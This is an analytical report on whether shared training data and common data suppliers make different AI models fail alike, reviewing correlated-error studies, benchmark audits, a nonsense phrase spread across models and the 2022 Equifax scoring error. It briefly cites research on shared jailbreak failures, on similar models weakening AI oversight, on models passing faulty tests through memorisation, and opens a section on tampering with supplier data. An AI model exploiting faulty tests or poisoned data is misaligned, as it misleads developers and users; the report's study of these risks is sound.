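A sample most clearly causes a failure when it leaves out a whole group of people. If the group makes up a share g of the population and the dataset contains n records drawn at random, the chance that the dataset leaves the group out is (1−g)ⁿ.

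If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 people, the chance that a randomly drawn dataset of 1,000 records includes no one from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, every model trained on the dataset may wrongly reject qualified people from the group, regardless of how many models there are or which random seeds they use. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more.

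Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid needing this extra data in general. In the worst case, reducing the chance that every model fails a particular person to γ (gamma) requires a dataset larger than ordinary accuracy would need, by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Their proof uses a population with one qualified type of person among many unqualified ones. If the qualified type is missing from the sample, the models have no data showing which unseen type is qualified. An accurate model can accept only a few types, because accepting more would cause too many errors. Even several models together therefore accept only a small share of the possible types, and more often than not they all reject the qualified one.

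The number of records needed grows only logarithmically, but the calculation assumes that the records are drawn at random from the whole population. If a supplier collects medical records only from city hospitals, a group that lives in remote villages may have no chance of appearing in them. A million more records from the same hospitals won't help, but a much smaller dataset from another source might.

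A shared dataset can still be better than separate ones. If ten lenders each buy their own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten miss the group is 0.37¹⁰, or about 0.005%. If they pool their money and share 10,000 records, the chance that the group is missing is the same. But with the pool, all ten lenders will almost certainly have some records of the group, while with separate datasets three or four will typically have none. For gaps of this kind, the total amount of data matters more than how the lenders divide it, which is a point in favour of large suppliers.

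### What splitting a dataset gains

Dividing the data can help with other kinds of error. A developer who has 2n records and wants two models can train one model on all the records and use it twice, or train a separate model on each half. The separate models will usually be a little less accurate, since each learns from less data, but they make different mistakes.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* uses a result by Aden-Ali and colleagues to compare the two choices for a simple method that picks any rule consistent with all its training records. Let d be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the available rules are. In the worst case, a single model's average error shrinks in proportion to (d/n) × log(n/d), while the average joint failure rate of the two separate models shrinks at least as fast as d/n. Splitting therefore improves this rate by a factor of log(n/d), which is about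 7 if d is 10 and n is 10,000, but the theory doesn't give the constants needed to calculate an actual error rate.

This result holds only if every label is correct and one of the available rules fits them all. Purchased data may not meet these conditions. If a supplier's answer key uses last year's tax threshold throughout, both halves of the dataset contain the same mistake, and two models trained on separate halves can both learn it.

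## Whether models trained on shared data make the same mistakes

There is plenty of evidence that AI models from different developers make the same mistakes, but much less that shared data is the reason, because researchers usually compare finished models without knowing what data they were trained on.

### Identical records and separate records

The claim that shared data makes models fail alike comes largely from an experiment in *Picking on the Same Person*. The researchers trained small groups of models in two ways. In some groups, every model learned from the same n records. In the others, each model learned from a separate set of n records from the same source. The researchers compared how often every model in a group failed on the same person.

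The experiments used three datasets. German Credit, a standard research dataset, covers 1,000 loan contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the loan amount exceeded 2,000. The second dataset came from a US census survey of 3.6 million people, and three models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The third held law-school records. The researchers tried logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

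Models trained on identical records generally failed together more often than models trained on separate records, even though their error rates were almost the same. In parts of the census results for logistic regression, however, models trained on separate records failed together just as often, or more. Cases in which every model fails are rare, so a handful can change the result. The gap also closed as the datasets grew, because two large samples from one source contain nearly the same information.

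This convergence limits what the experiment can show about suppliers. A mistake in all of a supplier's records, like the outdated tax threshold, would also be in the separate samples, so the comparison could not detect it. The experiment measures only the effect of sharing the chance features of one sample, and the effect of sharing a supplier's error could be much larger. The models in each group also had different tasks, so a joint failure on the census data meant misjudging the same person's job, income and insurance. Models with the same task would probably fail together more often.

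Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar check on a smaller scale. They trained pairs of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. They normally trained both probes in a pair on the same labelled claims. When they instead trained each probe on a separate half of the claims, the correlation between the probes' errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. The share of false claims that both probes classified as true did not change.

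The closest thing to a test on whole language models is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). In that study, small models' safety failures overlapped almost as much when their pretraining data differed (a correlation of 0.78) as when it was the same (0.81), though the data did affect how often they failed. However, all the models compared had the same safety training, and the result is about pretraining text, while most of what suppliers sell is used in post-training.

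### A shared pretrained model

Bommasani and colleagues expected that models built on the same pretrained model would also fail together more often. They tested this on two tasks, spotting earrings and spotting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some models on the photographs alone, starting from random weights. They built others from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, either by training a simple classifier on its unchanged output or by adjusting all its weights.

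The models that did not use CLIP failed together the most. The researchers guess that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from relying on those quirks. Among the models that did use CLIP, those that left it unchanged failed together more than those that adjusted it, as expected.

A second test used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four text-classification datasets. Leaving RoBERTa unchanged again produced the most joint failures. Adjusting all its weights gave about the same result as adjusting fewer than one in a thousand, so the number of weights two models share is a poor predictor of how similar their failures will be.

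If the guess about CLIP is right, starting from a broad pretrained model gives a developer some protection against the quirks of a small purchased dataset, which would weaken the case for worrying about suppliers. But a model can do without a quirk of the photographs because it can still learn from the correct labels. A wrong tax threshold is an error in the label itself, so the same protection may not apply.

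### The same wrong answers

Large comparisons of finished models began to appear in 2024 and 2025. The biggest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. It reports how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

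On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would choose the same one 12.7% of the time. When both models were wrong, their answers actually matched 42.3% of the time. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

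Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs matched most. On Hugging Face, a typical pair from different companies and with different architectures (the basic design of the network) had a predicted match rate of about 40%. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, accuracy mattered more. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points to a base of about 60%, but the predicted rate rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

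The regression did not include training data as a variable because the researchers could not observe it. The company variable may partly reflect shared data, but models from one company also share code, staff and methods. If two companies bought data from the same supplier, the regression would treat their models as having no supplier in common. Any supplier effect would then be included in the base rate, or it would look like an effect of accuracy if the makers of the most accurate models also bought the most data. We therefore can't tell from these results whether sharing a supplier has a large effect or none.

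Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found a similar pattern. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so a high rate of agreement proves little. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and divides the rest by the most that was possible. If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, for instance, the excess would be 9 points out of a possible 18, or 0.5. (The full version also takes account of which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it put on each option.)

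One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models in the same group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, meaning those that have had post-training. This is the one result in these comparisons that points towards post-training, the stage where purchased data matters most. It is only a hint, because developers also use similar post-training methods, and many of them train on text written by the same few leading models.

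There is also a hint in the other direction. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) grouped 37 models by their shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard test. With one method of grouping, proprietary models differed from each other much more than open models did. Bradley suspects that their training data was more varied. Large proprietary developers are the suppliers' main customers, so if shared suppliers were the chief cause of shared mistakes, one would expect proprietary models to be more alike than open ones. But the models in all three studies mostly date from 2024 or earlier, before much of the recent boom in purchased data, so both hints are weak evidence about the models in use now.

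### Forecasts by three companies' models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 events with known outcomes, taken from questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like one forecaster with some noise.

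The correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini is not good evidence that the models share mistakes. The study defines an error as the probability the model gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the same outcome goes into every model's error. If two forecasters independently pick each probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. Random guessing isn't a fair baseline for the three models, which forecast far better, but the example shows that errors can be highly correlated when the forecasts are unrelated. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

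The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models make the same mistakes. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

### Pairing models from different families

If models from one family make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. They again used probes to read each model's judgements, and counted how often both models in a pair judged the same false claim to be true.

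With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With the other type of probe, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation (0.35, compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

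Independent models with the same error rates would both have accepted about half of the false claims that both models accepted, so a modest drop in correlation doesn't change the total much. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, and the choice of pair mattered far more than the choice of family.

Even the drop in correlation is a little uncertain. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. The drop remained when the researchers left them out, but it was no longer statistically significant when they also limited the comparison to pairs of similar-sized models. There were few such pairs, so the test may have been too weak to detect the drop.

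Using models from different vendors also has limited benefit for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than answer questions. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using models from different vendors reduced this dependence, but even in the least dependent arrangement, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed.

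Most of these results are for pairs of models, not larger groups. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every joint rejection was necessarily a mistake. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) examined 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt changed even a single model's predictions somewhat.

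### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Models can miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and two models each miss 5% of it, while the other half is hard and they each miss 45%. Each model misses 25% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would miss the same 6.25% of the questions. If their errors are instead independent within each half, both will miss the same 10.25%, and the extra four points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

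In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) The method estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty, then uses these to predict how often each test-taker should be right. Agreement beyond that prediction counts as excess. They treated each answer option as a separate item to account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

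When the calculation left out question difficulty, the models seemed strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that difficulty mattered little, but they were testing a narrower question, whether hard questions explain why better models are more alike. They may be right about that even if difficulty explains much of the overall similarity.

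This objection is serious, but Jo and colleagues also give a strong reply to it. Their method infers a question's difficulty only from the answers of the models in the study, so a question that most of them miss counts as hard. If every model had learned last year's tax threshold from the same supplier, they would all miss questions about the threshold, and the method would rate those questions as hard instead of showing that the models shared a mistake.

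How similar a group of models looks can depend on which other models are in the analysis. When researchers analysed only OpenAI's models from the HELM data, they found almost no excess correlation, although models from one company surely have a lot in common. The similarity became visible as they added other companies' models. They got the same result with 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained to predict people's incomes. The forests looked independent until the researchers added other kinds of model, including 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

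Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models depend on each other. Researchers therefore can't determine from the data alone how much agreement is too much. They have to decide which causes of agreement not to count as dependence. A researcher asking whether AI models are more alike than students taking the same exam may well want to adjust for question difficulty. But that adjustment can hide a supplier's mistake, because a faulty record makes particular questions "difficult" for every model that learned from it.

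On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that did not correspond to accuracy or to subjects such as mathematics. The clusters better matched who had contributed the models and which family they belonged to. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real. They could not tell on HELM, the other leaderboard, because the models hardly differed except in overall ability.

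The same problem would make it harder to detect a supplier's influence on the leading models. If all the leading developers bought the same faulty dataset, researchers would have no leading model trained without it for comparison. Human experts could help judge whether the models failed because a question was hard. Tax accountants would find a question about this year's threshold easy, so if every model missed it, difficulty would be an unlikely cause.

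### Other causes of shared mistakes

Even where the similarity is real, suppliers are only one of several possible causes. Developers all train on large parts of the public web, so a misconception common there can reach every model without coming through a supplier. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus were biased on much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models picked up these biases from human writing. The correlation is based on only five topics, so it could easily be chance. It also doesn't show how the biases reached the models, since the experts whom suppliers hire may share them.

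Developers also train models on the output of other models. If two developers use answers from the same leading model, both of their models can copy its mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, partly to avoid this problem, but that doesn't exclude cases where one company trained its model on the output of another's. The strangest pair in Kim and colleagues' data was a Google model and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Buying some of the same training data is unlikely to produce such a close match.

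Similar methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Nearly all large language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and go through similar stages of training. Goel and colleagues studied models with a different architecture, Mamba, and found that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

Models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. Bradley found seven questions on MMLU-Pro for which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of the seven were faulty, with either an incorrect key or more than one correct option. Near-unanimous errors can therefore help find mistakes in a test, but they are rare. On most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the models did not all choose the same answer.

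Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. Those errors can account for at most a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model marked wrong on 30% of the test, but up to half for a model marked wrong on 6%. Another equally good model will give the same correct answers to the questions with wrong keys, and will also be marked wrong. Better models would then seem to have more mistakes in common, which is what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. Nobody knows how much of the trend this explains.

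Grading errors can greatly affect how correlated models' mistakes appear. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the leading models of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 41 questions that require combining facts from several documents. At first, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.43, and 47% of the questions missed by at least one model were missed by a majority of them. But the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". After a provisional correction, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share to 14%. The test can't show what caused the remaining overlap, because it had so few questions and the analysis didn't account for their difficulty.

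### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to compare models by whether their developers used the same data supplier. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading models because the purchases are confidential. But they could train their own models to test whether shared data leads to shared mistakes, and this would not be very expensive.

Researchers could take six open pretrained models from six developers and write four versions of a training set, each with 10,000 tax questions and answers. The first would be correct throughout. The second would have 200 answers that use last year's threshold. The third would have entirely different questions but 200 answers with the same outdated threshold, as if a supplier had used one guide to write exclusive sets for two customers. The fourth would have 200 answers with a wrong filing deadline. Training each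 model on each version three times, with different random seeds, would take 72 runs.

The researchers would then ask all the models new questions about the threshold, checking the key by hand, and count how often two models from different developers both gave last year's figure. Four kinds of pair would be worth comparing:

| Training sets of the two models | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| Both correct | No planted error |
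| Both with the threshold error, same questions | The error and the records |
| Both with the threshold error, different questions | The error but not the records |
| One with the threshold error, one with the deadline error | The number of faulty answers, but not the error |

The pairs trained on correct data would provide the null model. They would start from the same pretrained models and face the same test questions as the pairs trained on faulty records, so question difficulty, the public web and similar methods would affect both groups equally. If both models in a pair gave last year's figure on 5% of the questions after training on correct data and on 60% after training on the same faulty records, the planted error would be the cause. If the rates were 5% and 7%, the faulty records would have had little effect on the pretrained models, and the third premise would be doubtful, at least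 for errors of this size.

The pairs of models trained on different questions would show whether exclusive data offers any protection. If they failed together as often as the pairs trained on identical records, a developer who paid extra for exclusivity would still be exposed to the supplier's mistakes.

A wrong fact is the easiest defect to test, and the result might not hold for other defects. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with biased preference ratings and with a faulty grader in reinforcement learning. They would also need to try fewer faulty answers, perhaps 20 instead of 200, and mix the purchased questions with other training data, as real developers do. Small open models may absorb errors more or less readily than leading models, so it would help if at least one large developer ran the same test on its own models.

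## How a supplier's error or bias reaches many models

Expert review often misses honest mistakes in curated data, especially when the reviewers share the assumption that caused the mistake. Developers rarely publish audits of the training data they buy, so the best evidence comes from AI benchmarks, which contain the same kinds of tasks and graders, and from a three-week error at the credit bureau Equifax.

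### From an ambiguous instruction to a deployed model

Suppose a supplier hires people to decide 10,000 refund requests for an online shop, and sells the decisions to developers for training customer-service models. The supplier instructs the workers to approve a refund if the customer returned the item "within 30 days", but doesn't specify that the shop counts from the day of delivery. In 500 of the cases, the parcel arrived late, so the customer returned the item more than 30 days after ordering but less than 30 days after delivery.

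The order date is at the top of the workers' screen. Almost all of them count from it and refuse those 500 refunds.

The supplier then has a second worker repeat a sample of the cases. The two workers usually agree because both read the instruction the same way. If someone does count from delivery, the check flags that decision as an outlier, and a supervisor mistakes it for an error and changes it. The check therefore makes the data slightly worse, even though the agreement rate is very high.

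A developer buys the dataset and has its own staff review 200 random cases. About ten will involve late deliveries, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in 20,000, so the sample is large enough to include some. But reviewers who work from the supplier's instructions will accept all ten decisions, while a reviewer with the shop's actual policy would probably spot the problem within minutes.

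If the developer rewrites each case in three forms to get more training data, the 500 wrong refusals become 1,500, and the rewritten cases no longer match the supplier's records. The model learns to count the 30 days from the order date. A shop that spells out its policy when it sets up the model may well override this, but writing only "within 30 days" probably won't. Customers with late parcels could then get the same wrong refusal from every company whose model trained on the dataset.

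### Random slips and shared misreadings

The misreading makes 5% of the decisions wrong. Now suppose that the workers understand the policy but are in a hurry, and make a random slip in 5% of cases. The dataset again has about 500 wrong decisions, with a very different effect on the model:

| | Random slips | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all 10,000 cases | About 500 | 500 |
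| Wrong decisions among the 500 late deliveries | About 25 | 500 |
| What the model learns to do with late deliveries | Approve the refund | Refuse the refund |

If the mistakes are random, the data contains about 475 approvals of late deliveries and 25 refusals. A model that learns the usual decision for each kind of case will approve every late delivery, making it more accurate than its training data.

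Paying more people to decide each case reduces only random mistakes. If each worker gets 5% of cases wrong at random and the supplier takes the majority decision of three, the error rate falls to about 0.7%, because at least two workers have to be wrong on the same case. The rate stays at 5% if the errors come from all three misreading the instruction in the same way.

In practice, a mistake usually produces a mix of right and wrong decisions. If 40% of the workers misread the instruction about late deliveries, a model that learns the most common decision will still get those cases right, but one that reproduces the mix of decisions will get them wrong 40% of the time.

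Random errors can also do lasting damage where data is scarce. If a dataset has only one question about an unusual drug interaction, and its answer contains a typo in the dose, there are no other answers to outweigh the error. Every developer that trains on that record might teach its model the wrong dose.

### Faulty tasks in well-known benchmarks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, shows how much a careful check can miss. The tasks came from public code. For the 2024 release, three engineers hired by OpenAI independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. It later selected 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. Another team re-checked every problem they raised. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer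 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model fails are more likely to be broken. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 had serious faults that the original reviewers missed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. A training environment with such faults would penalise correct repairs and reward any attempt that guessed the hidden detail.

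Memorisation hid some of the faults in the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's published release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. All three companies' models had trained on the same public material, which could help them pass faulty tests.

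OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a data supplier, released this test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, though its tasks also came from existing code. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, because of an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. In one of them, The Decoder reports, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests accepted incomplete repairs.

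Humanity's Last Exam is closer to commissioned data. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from outside experts and rejected those that leading models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). This made the exam very hard, but it also made questions with wrong answer keys more likely to get through. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly. The rule keeps only 95 of the 950 sound questions but nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about a third.

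The exam's reviewers had little chance to catch such errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published studies and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Scale AI later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

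Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, ran a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*. They had outside experts review every question, compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to in-house experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The flaws ranged from incorrect answers to bad formatting, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. On questions where the original text or answer was wrong, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the corrections.

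All of these faults are in tests. Purchased training data may have fewer faults, or it may have more, because only the supplier and its customers see a private training environment, while anyone can examine a public benchmark.

### A nonsense phrase in several companies' models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, though it sounds like a laboratory technique. ZME Science traces it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Scanning software apparently joined words from neighbouring columns of text.

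Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology tried to find out when the phrase entered language models. One of them, Kevin Witzenberger, says in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* that models older than GPT-3 don't produce it. The researchers think it came from Common Crawl, the public web archive. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase.

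This phrase is so odd that two models are very unlikely to have invented it independently, as they might a wrong date. At least two companies probably had the same error in their training data, and neither company's filters removed it. The case is only indirect evidence about data suppliers, because nobody licensed or commissioned this text.

How the phrase reached Claude is less certain, because it had also spread to published papers. Human checkers of those papers didn't always recognise the mistake. Gizmodo reports that the publisher Elsevier first defended the phrase and later issued a correction.

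### The Equifax error of 2022

Equifax, one of the three largest credit bureaus in the United States, sells lenders credit scores and "attributes", which are figures calculated from a person's credit file, such as the number of inquiries within a month and the age of the oldest account (National Mortgage Professional, *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, 2022). Many lenders use this data in automated decisions, so the potential errors that Equifax reported to lenders are the closest precedent for a defect in licensed data.

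On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on an old system called the Online Model Server, which began calculating some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas such as FICO's used these attributes and produced wrong scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them could be wrong too, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025).

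Equifax began an investigation on March 22, partly fixed the fault on April 6 and finished the repair on April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). Lenders therefore kept receiving wrong scores for at least two weeks after the investigation began.

Equifax told Fannie Mae (2022), a company that buys mortgages from lenders, that about 12% of the scores issued in that period may have been wrong. Most of the changes were small. National Mortgage Professional reported that less than 9% of the mortgage scores moved by 10 points or less, less than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and less than 1% by more than 20. But the server handled so many people that even small percentages affected many of them. The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of the scores were at least 25 points too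 low. Equifax (2022) said that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision.

Lenders had little chance of noticing the fault, because a score of 690 that should have been 705 looks ordinary and the credit reports behind the scores were correct. SharperLending's *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), a reseller's notice to its customers, says that the fault affected requests in every format, including those sent through Equifax's more modern cloud service.

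That notice is dated May 19, about six weeks after the repair. Other lenders learned of the error at about the same time. Pending mortgage applications had to go through automated underwriting again with updated data (HousingWire, *Freddie Mac*). Fannie Mae later decided that lenders did not have to reassess loans because of this error alone, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

The story reached the general press on August 2, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had sent wrong scores to lenders including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial, according to *Scoring Mistake by Equifax Leads to Class Action Lawsuit Investigation*. KTVZ reported that Equifax issued a statement hours later.

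Equifax paid $485,000 to settle with Pennsylvania, where the fault had lowered the scores of about 51,000 people, and $725,000 to settle with New York, where it had lowered the scores of about 76,000. Equifax also reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers that had compensated their customers, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty in January 2025, which also covered failures in how Equifax handled consumers' disputes.

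The largest sum came in August 2026, when a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That is $25 each, before legal fees, if everyone makes a claim. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that Equifax denies wrongdoing and that the final hearing is on January 22, 2027.

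A similar fault in training data would last longer. Equifax supplied live data, so once it repaired the server, its new scores were correct. A model trained on faulty records keeps the mistake until its developer retrains or corrects it.

Many mortgage lenders also had a protection that developers may lack, because they get a score from each of the three big bureaus and use the middle one. If an applicant's correct scores are 700, 705 and 710, and a fault lowers the 705 to 680, the middle score falls only to 700. A developer can make this kind of comparison only if it has bought data on the same subject from several suppliers.

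### Whose judgement the data records

Shared raters can give several models the same slant. If 60% of a supplier's raters prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, short replies will win most comparisons. A developer that trains its model to score as highly as possible may then end up with one that nearly always gives short replies, and other developers that use the same raters may get the same result. An instruction to prefer concise replies could also give the models this slant, even if each developer had different raters.

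There is little public evidence about whose preferences suppliers record. Huxiu reports that early labelling jobs, such as marking stop signs in photographs, required only diligence, while Mercor now recruits mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write solutions and set grading standards. These experts presumably make fewer factual errors, but they are not a cross-section of the models' users. A lawyer from a large firm might write a rubric that rewards thorough advice to a company and marks down the plain answer that a tenant needs.

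Gaps in coverage are better documented. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched the questions in 29 benchmarks to the official task lists for 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five matching questions. The benchmarks covered the work of lawyers heavily but included very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor's list is incomplete, and training data may cover more occupations than benchmarks do. But Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic work through industries roughly in order of economic value. If other developers do the same, their models may all be weak in the same neglected jobs, even if the workers who produce the data make no mistakes.

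### When one firm makes both the training data and the test

Several suppliers of training data also make tests for AI models. Mercor runs the APEX benchmarks and holds their unpublished questions. According to Huxiu, it now also has a research department that covers the whole cycle of evaluation, data and post-training. UniPat makes ExpertEval, which has 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, each with about 22 grading conditions. Scale AI produced SWE-Bench Pro and helped produce Humanity's Last Exam.

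This makes commercial sense, because an accountant who can write a good training task can also write a good test question. But it can hide a defect from the buyer. Suppose the supplier of the refund data also sells a test with 100 refund cases, five of them late deliveries, and the same workers wrote the answer key. A model trained on the data refuses the late deliveries and scores 100, while a model that correctly counts from the day of delivery scores 95. The developer sees a five-point gain from the purchased data and might order more of it.

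On a test with a correct answer key, the two scores would be reversed. This can happen without bad faith, although a supplier that grades its own product also has a conflict of interest.

### What buyers catch

Buyers check their data, and some now put considerable effort into it. Huxiu reports that ByteDance has merged several purchasing and quality-inspection teams into one department. Another team divided its model's skills into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 specialised uses, and runs experiments to see which improve as it adds data.

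Some developers run data ablations, which compare models trained with and without a dataset, but these can easily miss a rare defect. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts the score of a model that is right 80% of the time by up to about 1.3 points in either direction. If late deliveries make up 0.5% of the questions, the misreading lowers the model's score by half a point, which is too little to notice. A test containing only late deliveries would expose the mistake, but the developer would have to suspect it first.

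Developers who use reinforcement learning also have good reason to discard tasks that the model always fails, since it learns nothing from them. This removes many badly broken tasks, such as those that require a function name the model would never produce. It doesn't remove a task that scores a wrong answer as correct if the model sometimes gives that answer. For example, a task with last year's tax threshold as its answer is likely to remain, because the model was probably trained on many older web pages that include that figure.

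AI models have made checking easier, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows, though engineers in that audit found about a quarter more broken tasks than the agents did. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with faults in questions and answer keys, so buyers could use it to decide which records to examine first. But a model that has learned the outdated threshold will approve answers that contain it.

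When a developer blacklists a bad supplier, as Huxiu describes, it protects only itself. It has little commercial reason to warn its rivals, who may keep training their models on the same faulty records.

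## What happens when a data supplier is hacked or tampered with

An intruder in a data supplier's systems can copy the data, change it, or both. Copying exposes secrets, such as what a developer wants its next model to learn and how it grades answers, but only changed data can make models misbehave. Reports of the best-known supplier breach, at Mercor in March 2026, describe only theft, so most evidence on tampering comes from experiments.

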